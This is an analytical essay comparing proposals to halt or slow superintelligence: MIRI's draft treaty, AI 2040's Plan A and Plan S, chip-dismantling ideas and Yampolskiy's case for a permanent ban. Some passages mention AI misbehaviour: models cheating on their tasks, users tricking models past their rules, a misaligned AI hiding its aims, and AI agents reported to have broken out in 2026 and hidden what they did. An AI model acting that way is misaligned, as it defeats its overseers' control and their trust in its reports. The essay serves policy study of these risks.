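Governments would enforce the limits mainly by tracking chips, which are easier to find than software. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a registered and monitored data centre. At a realistic 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist could therefore train small models in private, but an illegal large run would take too long to be practical. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours.

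Countries would have 120 days to find and register all these clusters. In an appendix to the draft agreement, the MIRI team expects inspectors to reach the largest data centres on the first day and those with more than 100 chips by about day 100, but not to reach the smallest until the second year. The deadline therefore looks unrealistic for small clusters, and chips that a government deliberately hid could take even longer to find.

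Making new chips in secret would be hard. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to manufacture those processors. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

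Inspectors would also need to know what people were using the chips for. They could install cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training a model with 2025 methods takes much faster connections than running one. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

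Running existing models would stay legal, so people could keep using the chatbots they have. The draft allows this partly because running the models of August 2025 didn't seem to help much towards building superintelligence. That is harder to believe at the end of 2026, because a model that can prove famous conjectures can probably also help find better ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI can do much of AI development itself, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take more intrusive monitoring. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need those controls from the start.

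### Catching and punishing violations

Any member could request a surprise inspection, and if the Council agreed by consensus, the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. The consensus requirement is a weakness because it would let China or the United States block inspections on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services watching the other, and whistleblowers could get asylum.

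If a country or company tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans, or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centre, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME. Unlike his proposal, the draft would require the attacker to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and would forbid it from using the attack to annex territory or change a government. Members could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but they would first have to give up or disable their large chip clusters, and they could still face attack afterwards.

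Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They answer that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That argument applies only if somebody solves alignment, so it is an odd one for pessimists to make. If the first superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI expects, the choice is between more surveillance and extinction.

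### Limits on research

Limits on computation would gradually stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about four years and fall below the limit. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the factor might be 60, in which case it would take just over one year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone provided roughly two years' worth of savings.

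*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as computation. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to train AI outside monitored data centres. Part of the treaty's technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on medical AI, self-driving cars, climate models and other specialised uses would stay legal.

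Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted topics, tracking their jobs and placing auditors in some organisations. The MIRI team estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this look feasible. American courts might object on First Amendment free speech grounds, and MIRI published a separate paper on that risk in September 2025. US law already makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

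### What alignment researchers could still do

The draft has no special rules for alignment research, so the general limits would decide what researchers could do:

| Alignment work | Status during the halt |
|---|---|
| Theory of goals and agency | Legal, unless it also leads to much better ways of training general AI |
| Testing existing models or studying how they work inside | Legal |
| Training experiments up to 10²² FLOP | Legal, unless the method itself counts as restricted research |
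| Larger experiments within the limits | Legal with inspectors' approval and only with methods on the approved list |
| Training methods that also make general AI much more capable | Banned, or legal only under supervision |
| Building a stronger model to see whether a method still works on it | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP without an exception |

Many of today's experiments would still be allowed. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) the model learns from. A researcher could therefore train an existing model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion more tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP. Most experiments on how models acquire or lose bad behaviors need far less compute.

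Inventing new training methods would be harder. Scher and colleagues would treat an unfamiliar method in a larger experiment as evidence that somebody had done restricted research. Yet finding new ways to train AI is a large part of alignment research, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too. The technical body could grant exceptions, such as for safety evaluations, if its director considered them safe and neither the United States nor China objected.

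Under the draft treaty, researchers could no longer keep building slightly stronger systems and correcting their mistakes, as Belrose recommends, and no one could build new AI capable of taking over alignment research, as Carlsmith hopes. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they expect so little from such plans. They admit that automating the research might work if companies were much more careful than they are now. But they share Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that an AI good enough to do the research would be dangerous, and they call depending on this plan an irresponsible gamble.

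Someone who expects more from experiments will think a halt would sacrifice much more. Critics of the draft have argued that, besides time, alignment researchers need plenty of computing power and capable AI to study and to help them. A defender replied that researchers who got stuck could ask the international body for more. But the officials deciding would have good reason to refuse, since people would blame them for an experiment that went wrong and hardly anyone would notice one that never took place.

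The draft would require members to help develop better ways of monitoring chips, but none of its fifteen articles requires them to pay for alignment research. An appendix mentions alignment research as something for the world to work on once the halt is in place. The earlier version on the book's website invited voluntary contributions to that research.

### When governments would lift the halt

The agreement would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years, and the United States and China could amend it whenever both agreed. Outside the treaty text, Scher and colleagues suggest an exit condition, the test a halt has to pass before governments lift it. It might include:

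- an alignment field that has been solving alignment-related problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution

Governments could add their own requirements, for instance about unemployment or the concentration of power. The list doesn't specify who would judge whether the requirements had been met, or how many years of success would be enough.

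The list also fits badly with Yudkowsky's view of alignment research. If today's institutions can't tell real progress from bogus progress, researchers could spend ten years on problems that don't matter, agree that they had succeeded and convince both governments. During a halt, the years of success would also have to come from models no stronger than existing ones, and MIRI considers good results on such models poor evidence about a superintelligence.

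The list would still help governments see when they were not ready. Scher and colleagues pointed out that developers couldn't reliably stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules, or stop models from cheating on their tasks, though both problems should be far easier than aligning a superintelligence. If the field still hadn't solved them after ten years, it clearly wouldn't be ready. Even if it had, governments wouldn't know whether its methods would work on a superintelligence.

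Requiring both countries to agree gives some protection against ending the halt too early. If each government had a 20 percent chance of approving an unsafe plan, and they judged independently, the chance that both would approve it would be only 4 percent. In practice they would probably listen to the same scientists and make the same mistakes. Even a 4 percent chance of error at each three-yearly review adds up to about one in three over thirty years. Governments could reconsider a wrong refusal at the next review, but they might not be able to reverse a wrong approval.

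One defender of the draft sees little point in a more detailed exit condition, because people will know much more by the time it matters, and the international body can then judge any safety evidence that researchers present. That is a sensible reason to leave the details for later, but it doesn't help if no institution can judge the evidence.

Not knowing when a halt would end is no reason not to start one. A serious danger is enough reason for governments to begin a halt, but they need good evidence of safety to end it, so the less they can tell about alignment research, the longer they should wait. The risk is that they might keep waiting after somebody had found a real solution. MIRI would regret that too, having written in 2024 that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence.

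### Whether enhanced researchers would only move the problem

In a footnote to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI conceded that regulators may have trouble telling when it has become safe to resume AI development. Its answer was Soares's proposal to pursue brain emulation or human enhancement instead, where success would be easier to recognise.

This is partly true of enhancement, since psychologists can test whether people solve hard problems with known answers. It is less true of emulation, where partial success is hard to define. But in MIRI's plan, the enhanced researchers are supposed to design a safe superintelligence, and when they said they had done it, officials of ordinary intelligence would have to decide whether to believe them. Officials who can't judge alignment work today couldn't check that design either.

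Examiners would have an easier task in one way, because they could judge the researchers instead of the design. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people with sufficiently enhanced intelligence would know which of their designs will work. Examiners could test this by asking such people to design unfamiliar machines or predict the results of new experiments, and counting how often they were wrong when they felt sure. To be 95 percent confident that someone's error rate is below 1 percent, examiners would need about 300 correct answers in a row, or about 3,000 for an error rate below 0.1 percent.

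Good judgement about machines and experiments might not carry over to superintelligence. MIRI makes the same objection to relying on tests of AI, but the objection is weaker for people. People don't suddenly become far more capable between the test and the real task, and they would die along with everyone else if the design failed. They could still share a mistake, especially if they had grown up together, or hide their ambitions. Governments could ask groups that grew up apart to look for faults in each other's designs, and treat serious disagreement as a reason to wait.

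The researchers might also be able to explain their solution to others. It took Einstein to find general relativity, but thousands of physicists can now follow it. If alignment is similar, officials could ask a much larger group of ordinary experts to check the solution. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such experts can recognise a real solution, but so far the experts have had no correct solution to compare with the bad ones.

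### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, researchers and public figures launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will happen safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

A consensus of scientists could be wrong for the same reasons as in MIRI's draft. The Statement's condition is also looser, because it requires agreement but no record of success, and it doesn't specify whose agreement counts. Scientists at AI companies might reach a consensus fairly soon, but one that had to include Yudkowsky might never form.

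MIRI's draft has no equivalent of the condition about public support, and under it the American and Chinese governments could end the halt without asking anyone else. Voters would all bear the risk of a superintelligence, which is a good reason to ask whether they accept it. Their approval would be little evidence that the superintelligence is safe, because they can't tell whether it is. But a referendum would show whether they accept the risk more clearly than any existing test can show whether an AI is aligned.

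The Statement's broad wording lets people sign it whether or not they expect alignment research to succeed. But its requirement that scientists agree superintelligence can be built "controllably" fits poorly with MIRI's plan, which is for a superintelligence that nobody has to control. Even if enhanced researchers built one, a strict reader could object that scientists had never agreed it was controllable.

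## AI 2040: a managed slowdown or a full shutdown

MIRI's draft treaty would stop anyone from building the more capable AI systems that Carlsmith hopes will do most alignment research. In July 2026 AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that is also very worried about superintelligence, published *AI 2040*, a plan that depends on building those systems. It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look*.

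AI 2040 recommends Plan A, in which AI development continues slowly up to about the level of the best human experts and then stops. It also sketches Plan S, a full shutdown. Both plans need an agreement with China and a way to find its chips. The plans differ on whether people should build expert-level AI before anyone has solved alignment.

### Plan A

In the scenario, several alarming advances in the late 2020s persuade an American president to offer China a deal. The two countries shut down large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029 and have an inspection system ready by 2030. Companies then resume training new models, but only in monitored data centres and below a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it.

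Kokotajlo explained the principles behind this in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He wants to buy time, but he also wants AI companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, and companies in other countries to catch up so nobody has a monopoly. He also wants progress to be reversible. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, each close to the rival's territory. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its new centres before the other could seize them, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before.

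Change would still feel rapid under the managed slowdown. *AI 2040* projects that the economy would grow by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and that only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37. Governments would limit computing power through a cap-and-trade scheme and use the proceeds to pay for a citizens' dividend.

Meanwhile, the expert-level AIs would work on alignment. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the AIs would first help make themselves trustworthy enough to do honest research, then spend tens of billions of researcher-years on the larger alignment problem. In the best case, they would replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that people could prove to be aligned. Around 2040, governments would give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear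 weapons, and superintelligence would follow. If nobody had solved alignment by then, governments could extend the pause indefinitely.

### Plan S

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes Plan S as a ban on AI research that uses large amounts of computing power. Nobody could start a new large training run. Countries would declare their chips and inspectors would visit the sites, but governments wouldn't need access to each other's code because there would be no new research to check. The document compares Plan S to MIRI's proposal. In the document, the two governments follow Plan S for six months in 2029 before moving on to Plan A.

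AI 2040 describes a lasting shutdown in which AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress slows to a tenth of its earlier pace or less. Chip factories keep expanding, though slowly and under regulation. The main drawback, according to AI 2040, is that the deal will probably break down eventually.

Allowing the factories to expand makes that drawback worse. One reader pointed out in the online discussion of the scenario that if a shutdown ended after chips had been getting better and cheaper for several decades, the race that followed could be much faster than the one the shutdown stopped. The reader suggested instead reducing the number of chips and factories and banning research on more efficient chips.

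A co-author told another reader that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". He admitted describing it in less detail and leaving its ending open. The scenario therefore compares Plan A, which has more than a dozen supplements, with a plan that nobody fully worked out, and a more careful version of Plan S might do better.

A shutdown has the advantage of needing fewer difficult decisions. In one episode of Plan A, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes, although each country could destroy the other's most valuable investments. One Plan A author replied that the team had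 considered adding more structure and would accept a better proposal. Under Plan S there would still be disputes about what counts as AI research, but inspectors wouldn't have to judge the safety of every new training method.

The review also warns that under Plan A, governments could monitor most uses of AI at a time when nearly everything people do would involve it. The author conceded that only Plan S could plausibly be less worrying in this respect. A commenter argued that only Plan S can prevent a dangerous concentration of power, because whoever runs a slowdown can always choose a version that gives them more control. Although a shutdown would also give its inspectors power, it wouldn't give anyone a billion expert-level AIs.

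### Reasons not to wait too long

Alexander worries most that a long pause agreement would collapse before anyone had used the time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over the war in Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme lasted barely two years. He concludes that governments should get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

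These examples leave it unclear how long an agreement to pause AI could last. New START and the treaty before it together held for a few decades, which is as long as many supporters of a long pause are asking for. But the Iran deal shows that an agreement can fail almost at once, and a pause that did so wouldn't last even ten years.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of lasting 25 years would be about 18 percent. The author considers the risk of breakdown the main reason to prefer Plan A to Plan S, the full shutdown. If the agreement fails after 12 years, Plan A may already have produced several years of research by expert-level AIs, while Plan S will have produced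 only what people could do with older models.

If the deal collapsed, the world could also be worse off than before it was made. Chips would have accumulated, and Kokotajlo thinks the countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He therefore wants to be able to destroy the new data centres.

Hidden chips are another limit. Alexander reports that the team estimates governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, most of them in huge data centres and the others through sales records. If a government used the remaining 1.5 percent for a secret military project, the team calculates that the project would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage.

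A reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years for work that would take about one year in a race. An author answered that progress depends heavily on computing power. The scenario's secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s. The world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, and half are used for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing power for research.

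The team's median estimate of hidden computing for a competent Chinese project is 0.5 percent of the world total, or about a million H100s in early 2029. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 is already larger than the scenario's whole secret project. Many of these chips may be in ordinary data centres that inspectors could find, but smuggled chips are the hardest to trace through sales records.

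Plan A would also help a secret project in one way, because companies would publish their research. The authors estimate that about two-thirds of progress in algorithms would leak. They accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and they want outside experts to be able to check the companies' safety claims. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the open ones, or is on course to, at around 20 percent.

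Even without a secret project, better chips and algorithms would make a pause harder to enforce, and eventually a university would have enough equipment to train a dangerous AI. MIRI's draft would restrict research for this reason. Alexander thinks people could slow this progress with little sacrifice, but stopping it might require measures that look authoritarian or a general slowdown in economic growth.

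Finally, Alexander argues that other dangers would continue during a pause, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and falling birth rates, all of which he thinks AI might help address. As alignment improves, the danger from building AI falls, while the total risk from waiting grows. He thinks waiting would become more dangerous than building after some decades, not centuries. If alignment isn't improving, this gives no reason to hurry, because an AI that kills everyone wouldn't protect people from the other dangers. MIRI would therefore put that point much later, or say that nobody can yet tell when it would come.

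### Stopping the chips instead

A staff member at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, worked on the scenario for months but doesn't think Plan A is the best option. He prefers either a version of Plan S that gains more than 25 years or a variant he calls Plan A*, which keeps much of Plan A but heavily restricts the supply of computing power and lets algorithms improve. He thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years by itself in many cases.

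Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach, letting computing power grow while slowing the improvement of algorithms. Algorithms are harder to control than hardware because ideas spread easily, while inspectors can count chips and guard buildings. Plentiful chips would also let companies use safer but less efficient methods. For example, governments could ban AI systems that reason in a form people can't read, and companies could make up for the lost efficiency with larger training runs.

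One participant in the discussion doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model slightly smarter. Academics alert an overworked American agency, but by the time its talks with Indian regulators make progress, rivals have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a big diplomatic fight over a slightly better model. He trusted governments far more to control chips, factories and chipmaking machines, because these are physical objects.

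He proposed dismantling the chip supply chain. The United States, its allies and China would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the advanced factories, the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips, and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the teams that know how to build all this. He estimated that if the agreement later failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train advanced AI again, and they could use that time to negotiate another agreement.

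This answers much of the worry about collapse, since a failed agreement would no longer lead immediately to a race. China's attempt to build its own EUV machine gives some idea of how long rebuilding might take. Another commenter cited a report that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in 2025. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for one in 2028, about nine years after the effort began. A country that had already built such machines might move faster, especially if it had secretly kept the designs. The Chinese prototype also shows that governments would have to dismantle more than one company's production.

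The economic cost of a full shutdown would be huge. The participant who proposed it thought the stock market might fall at most twice as far as under Plan A, since investors would panic at the start of a slowdown too. One reply was that delaying enormous growth by a hundred years must cost much more than delaying it by ten. Phones, cars and hospital equipment also use advanced chips, so many people who never use AI would notice the loss.

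### Kokotajlo's answer about covert projects

Kokotajlo thought dismantling chips might be as good as Plan A or better, but wasn't sure. He objected that it would make hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would have little effect on the balance of power because everyone else would have far more. If everyone else had dismantled theirs, the same project might be the most advanced in the world.

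Kokotajlo imagined the year 2040, with the economy recovered and negotiations over restarting AI stuck. In this scenario, the secret project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow a few years later. He said the team had tried to model such situations and that he didn't think the answer was obvious either way.

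The supporter of dismantling was less afraid of this. If the United States and China feared AI enough to destroy their own factories, he thought, neither would be likely to start a secret project, and nobody else could hide 100,000 chips. He put the chance that spies would discover a secret project at over 70 percent, and he expected somebody to bomb it if they did. He also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use and that a secret project would have trouble replacing them.

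He added that a secretly built AI could do more with its advantage under Plan A, because it could try to take over some of the enormous data centres and robot factories that would already exist. Without them, it would have to build an industry first, and other countries would probably notice.

Both arguments seem right, but about different stages of a secret project. Dismantling makes the project more likely to get ahead, and Plan A makes it easier for the resulting AI to use its lead. Another participant objected that each country would gain by cheating no matter how dangerous it thought AI was, so shared fear might not prevent it. Much depends on how well inspectors could find hidden chips, which nobody has tested on this scale.

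### What the extra decades would be for

Supporters of a long pause have to explain why the world would be better prepared at the end of it. One supporter notes that few people in 1926 would have expected France and Germany to become close allies. He would feel much better about slowly restarting AI in 2126 if the United States and China were on similar terms by then. But a pause that began in 1926 would have included the Second World War before France and Germany became allies.

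A reader asked why Plan S left out human enhancement. The author who replied said he had kept the shorter scenarios brief, knew the subject would offend people, and thought it less important than others did. He added that better public debate and reliable lie detectors might also prepare the world, and that very intelligent children might just build superintelligence faster. The reader answered that enhancement was exactly what people would do with the extra time. He thought the authors preferred Plan A partly because they didn't see what else the time could be used for, and he compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk.

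The reader turned out to mean raising the whole population's average intelligence by three standard deviations, while the author had assumed a small group of exceptional people. The author thought the reader's version would take at least 40 years and would probably not happen even in 60. That is a strong objection to enhancing everyone, but not to MIRI's hope, which requires only enough researchers to solve alignment. However, those researchers would still take a generation to grow up, and Plan A would be over by then.

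The reader suspected that the real disagreement was about how hard alignment is. For all he knew, people today were further from understanding it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Someone who believes that will not expect alignment to be solved by 2040 unless AI can do the research.

### Whether AI can do the research

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that ten years would probably not be enough for humans alone to solve alignment. But he found it plausible that a billion AIs could solve it in a few years if they were at the level of human researchers, thought 100 times as fast as people, and were honestly trying to help.

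These assumptions explain why he doesn't simply want the longest possible pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. At 100 times that speed, the five years from 2035 to 2040 would contain 500 years of thinking. A shutdown of 25 or even 50 years would leave human researchers far short of the time they might need.

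The figure of 500 years is generous, because researchers also have to train models and wait for the results, and an AI that thinks faster doesn't make a training run finish 100 times sooner. But even a tenth of that progress would be more than a 25-year shutdown would allow, if the AIs' work was any good. If it was useless or deliberately misleading, governments would have accepted the danger of building expert-level AI and gained almost nothing.

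The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50 percent with a crude ten-year slowdown that limits computing power but makes no exceptions for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the 95 percent estimate depends on the plan going well, which is much of what people dispute. The author gives no estimate for a shutdown of 25 years or more, with or without enhanced researchers.

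MIRI objects to using AI to solve alignment, arguing that an AI able to solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would already be dangerous. People would have to trust that AI before they had the solution meant to make it trustworthy.

Plan A avoids part of this by keeping each AI at about human level and relying on their numbers and speed. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that speed doesn't improve judgement. If today's best researchers can't tell a real solution from a convincing mistake, a billion fast copies of them would produce convincing mistakes in far greater numbers. Improving the AIs' judgement might require making them more capable than Plan A allows.

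That reply is weaker against MIRI's other view, that the work may take several generations of researchers. If researchers of ordinary ability could finish it in a century or two, fast AIs of similar ability could in principle finish it much sooner. The difficulty would then be whether the AIs were honestly trying, more than whether they were intelligent enough.

Kokotajlo takes that difficulty seriously. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a misaligned AI might understand its situation and hide its real aims until it no longer needed to. Alexander hopes that human-level AIs will be less able than a superintelligence to scheme consistently, and that early research will make them reliable enough for the later work. Until then, the plan depends on containing the AIs that do the research and watching them closely. According to the plan, this could work for human-level AIs but not for a superintelligence.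 The OpenAI agents that broke out in 2026 and hid what they had done were a bad sign for this assumption, though their developers were racing and had prepared far less carefully than Plan A would require.

A billion expert-level AIs could also be dangerous together, even if none was superhuman alone. One reader doubted that people could still choose whether to hand over power after years alongside millions of such AIs. An author replied that governments would have to pause at a lower level of capability if AI at the level of top experts couldn't be controlled, and spread the plan over more years if alignment took longer than expected.

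With both changes, Plan A would become much more like Plan S. If governments decided that even slightly stronger models were too dangerous to build, the two plans would be almost identical. The two sides could therefore agree on a treaty, inspections and an immediate stop, and decide whether to restart once they knew more. They would still disagree about how to learn more, because Plan A's supporters expect to learn most from building each new model, while MIRI thinks one of those models could kill everyone.

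Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve alignment if governments carried out Plan A very well. But he and his co-authors see only a 5 to 20 percent chance that anything like it will happen, and even then he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. He told Rodriguez and Cox that, all things considered, "we are not going to solve these problems in time". His median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so governments may have only about two years to agree on either plan.

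## Permanent bans proposed by those who think control is impossible

MIRI's treaty and both plans in AI 2040 would allow governments to build superintelligence one day. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, asked for a permanent ban because he thinks no amount of preparation could make superintelligence safe.

### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, asks how humanity could stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. His main argument runs roughly like this:

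1. AI will eventually improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people, so developers have to solve this hardest case, and they get only one chance.
2. Such an AI could end humanity, so anything less than complete safety is not enough.
3. Either people or the AI will have the final say.
4. If people have it, some of them will give contradictory or malicious orders.
5. If the AI has it, people are no longer in control.
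6. So no arrangement gives people both control and safety.

He illustrates the choice with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car takes the order literally, it stops in the middle of the motorway. A car with some common sense pulls onto the hard shoulder, and one that understands people better guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. The most independent car doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that exercise would do them good. As the car relies more on its own judgement, foolish orders matter less, but the passenger also has less control.

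The trade-off is real, but it supports a ban only if safety has to be complete. Yampolskiy writes that where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is very different from a nine-in-ten chance, and people already live with some risk from nuclear weapons, which fallible humans control. A permanent ban couldn't meet his standard either, because it would have to stop every secret project for as long as humanity exists. That is much like the "perpetual safety machine" he says nobody can build.

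Yampolskiy also concedes that losing control to an AI wouldn't necessarily threaten humanity's existence. MIRI's plan is for a superintelligence that shares humanity's goals and that nobody has to control. By his definition, that plan would fail even if everyone lived happily under that superintelligence. Wanting humans to go on governing themselves is a reasonable view about what makes a good future, but it doesn't show that a benevolent superintelligence is impossible.

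He also rejects MIRI's preferred route, writing that genetic enhancement or uploading would replace humanity with what is essentially a different species. He thinks joining people to machines wouldn't help for long, because the brain would become the slow part of the combined system and eventually drop out of it.

Yampolskiy adds that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, and that computer scientists normally rule out unsolvability before they invest in a problem. It seems sensible to require such a proof before letting a company build superintelligence. But the lack of a proof is only weak evidence that no solution exists, since mathematicians worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years without knowing whether anyone could prove it. Yampolskiy writes at one point in his paper that nobody currently knows the status of the problem "with any degree of confidence", and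 elsewhere that it is not solvable. The Scientific American article that relies on his work repeats only the second claim.

### What computer science rules out

Yampolskiy also has a formal proof. According to *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such proofs, it depends on a paradox of self-reference like the one Kurt Gödel used to find limits in mathematics. For example, an AI given the order "Disobey me" disobeys if it obeys and obeys if it disobeys, so no AI can follow every possible order. The survey notes that this rules out only perfect control in degenerate cases, and that the same proof applies to humans. Armies function even though sergeants don't have perfect control of soldiers in this sense.

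A more serious argument starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

The result also applies to safety. Adding one harmful instruction to the end of any harmless program creates a new program that does harm only if the original stops. Anyone with a checker that recognised every harmful program could use it to solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

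But developers only have to check the program they want to run, and Turing's proof doesn't prevent them from choosing one they can verify. Similarly, no general method can determine which equations have whole-number solutions, yet anyone can see that x + 2 = 5 has one. Yampolskiy himself gives the example of a noughts-and-crosses program, which people can verify line by line and which he calls fully controllable. Developers could even use a checker that rejects any program it can't prove safe. It would reject many safe programs, but no unsafe one would pass, provided that the definition of "safe" was right.

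Most of the difficulty lies in that proviso. Nobody has a formal definition of harm to humanity, and a large neural network is nothing like a program for noughts and crosses. These are good reasons to think nobody will verify a superintelligence soon, but, much like MIRI's reasons, they concern present knowledge and methods.

Yampolskiy's strongest point may be that a self-improving AI would have to stay safe through every later version of itself. If each new version had a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of a failure somewhere in the first 100 versions would be 63 percent, and it would keep rising towards certainty. But if the chance started at 1 percent and halved with each version, because each was better at checking its successor, the total chance of failure would never exceed 2 percent. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's view that a real impossibility proof would have to show that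 no design can keep this total low. Neither Gödel's paradox nor the halting problem shows that. However, nobody has shown how to build an AI whose failure rate falls this way, and the first version would have to be safe to begin with.

So the theorems don't establish that control is impossible, and even a proof that perfect control is impossible wouldn't settle which policy to adopt. At least one philosopher who accepts that complete containment is impossible recommends managing the risk instead. An essay in the magazine Persuasion calls for an international prohibition because "there is no technical solution in sight", which is easier to defend than the claim that control is impossible. That supports a ban now, but not one that continues after somebody finds a solution.

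A real proof that control is impossible would still be valuable. Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, observed that it would make a ban easier to agree on, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI.

### Ordinary life, with narrow AI

People who want a permanent ban see it as the goal rather than a way to gain time. They want people to keep running their own affairs, with AI as a set of tools. Some supporters of an open-ended stop want much the same thing but don't insist that the stop be permanent. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues against building AI that is better than people at most things: "Not now, perhaps not ever." Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, proposes indefinite limits on the computation used to train a network and on how fast it runs. He expects systems below those limits to provide nearly all the benefits people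 really want. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and prefers controllable tools.

Aguirre points out that humanity has given up other technologies, including human cloning and germline engineering. These examples fit poorly with MIRI's hopes for genetic enhancement.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described a milder version in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for voice models and for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable and helping to secure critical infrastructure. Hendrycks also said that the leading companies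 other than Google have few people working on healthcare, and some have one or none. If he is right, a pause on their largest models would delay fewer medical advances than their advertising suggests, although a general model might help doctors and biologists even if its developer has no dedicated healthcare team.

Stop AI wants governments to destroy every existing model at the level of GPT-4 or above, disband the companies devoted to building them, and forbid all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would first limit training to 10²⁵ FLOP, then lower the limit to 10¹² FLOP for all neural networks to stay ahead of better algorithms. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone train a model with ten billion times as much compute as that lower limit without approval. At the speed assumed for that treaty, one Nvidia H100 would reach the lower limit in a thousandth of a second.

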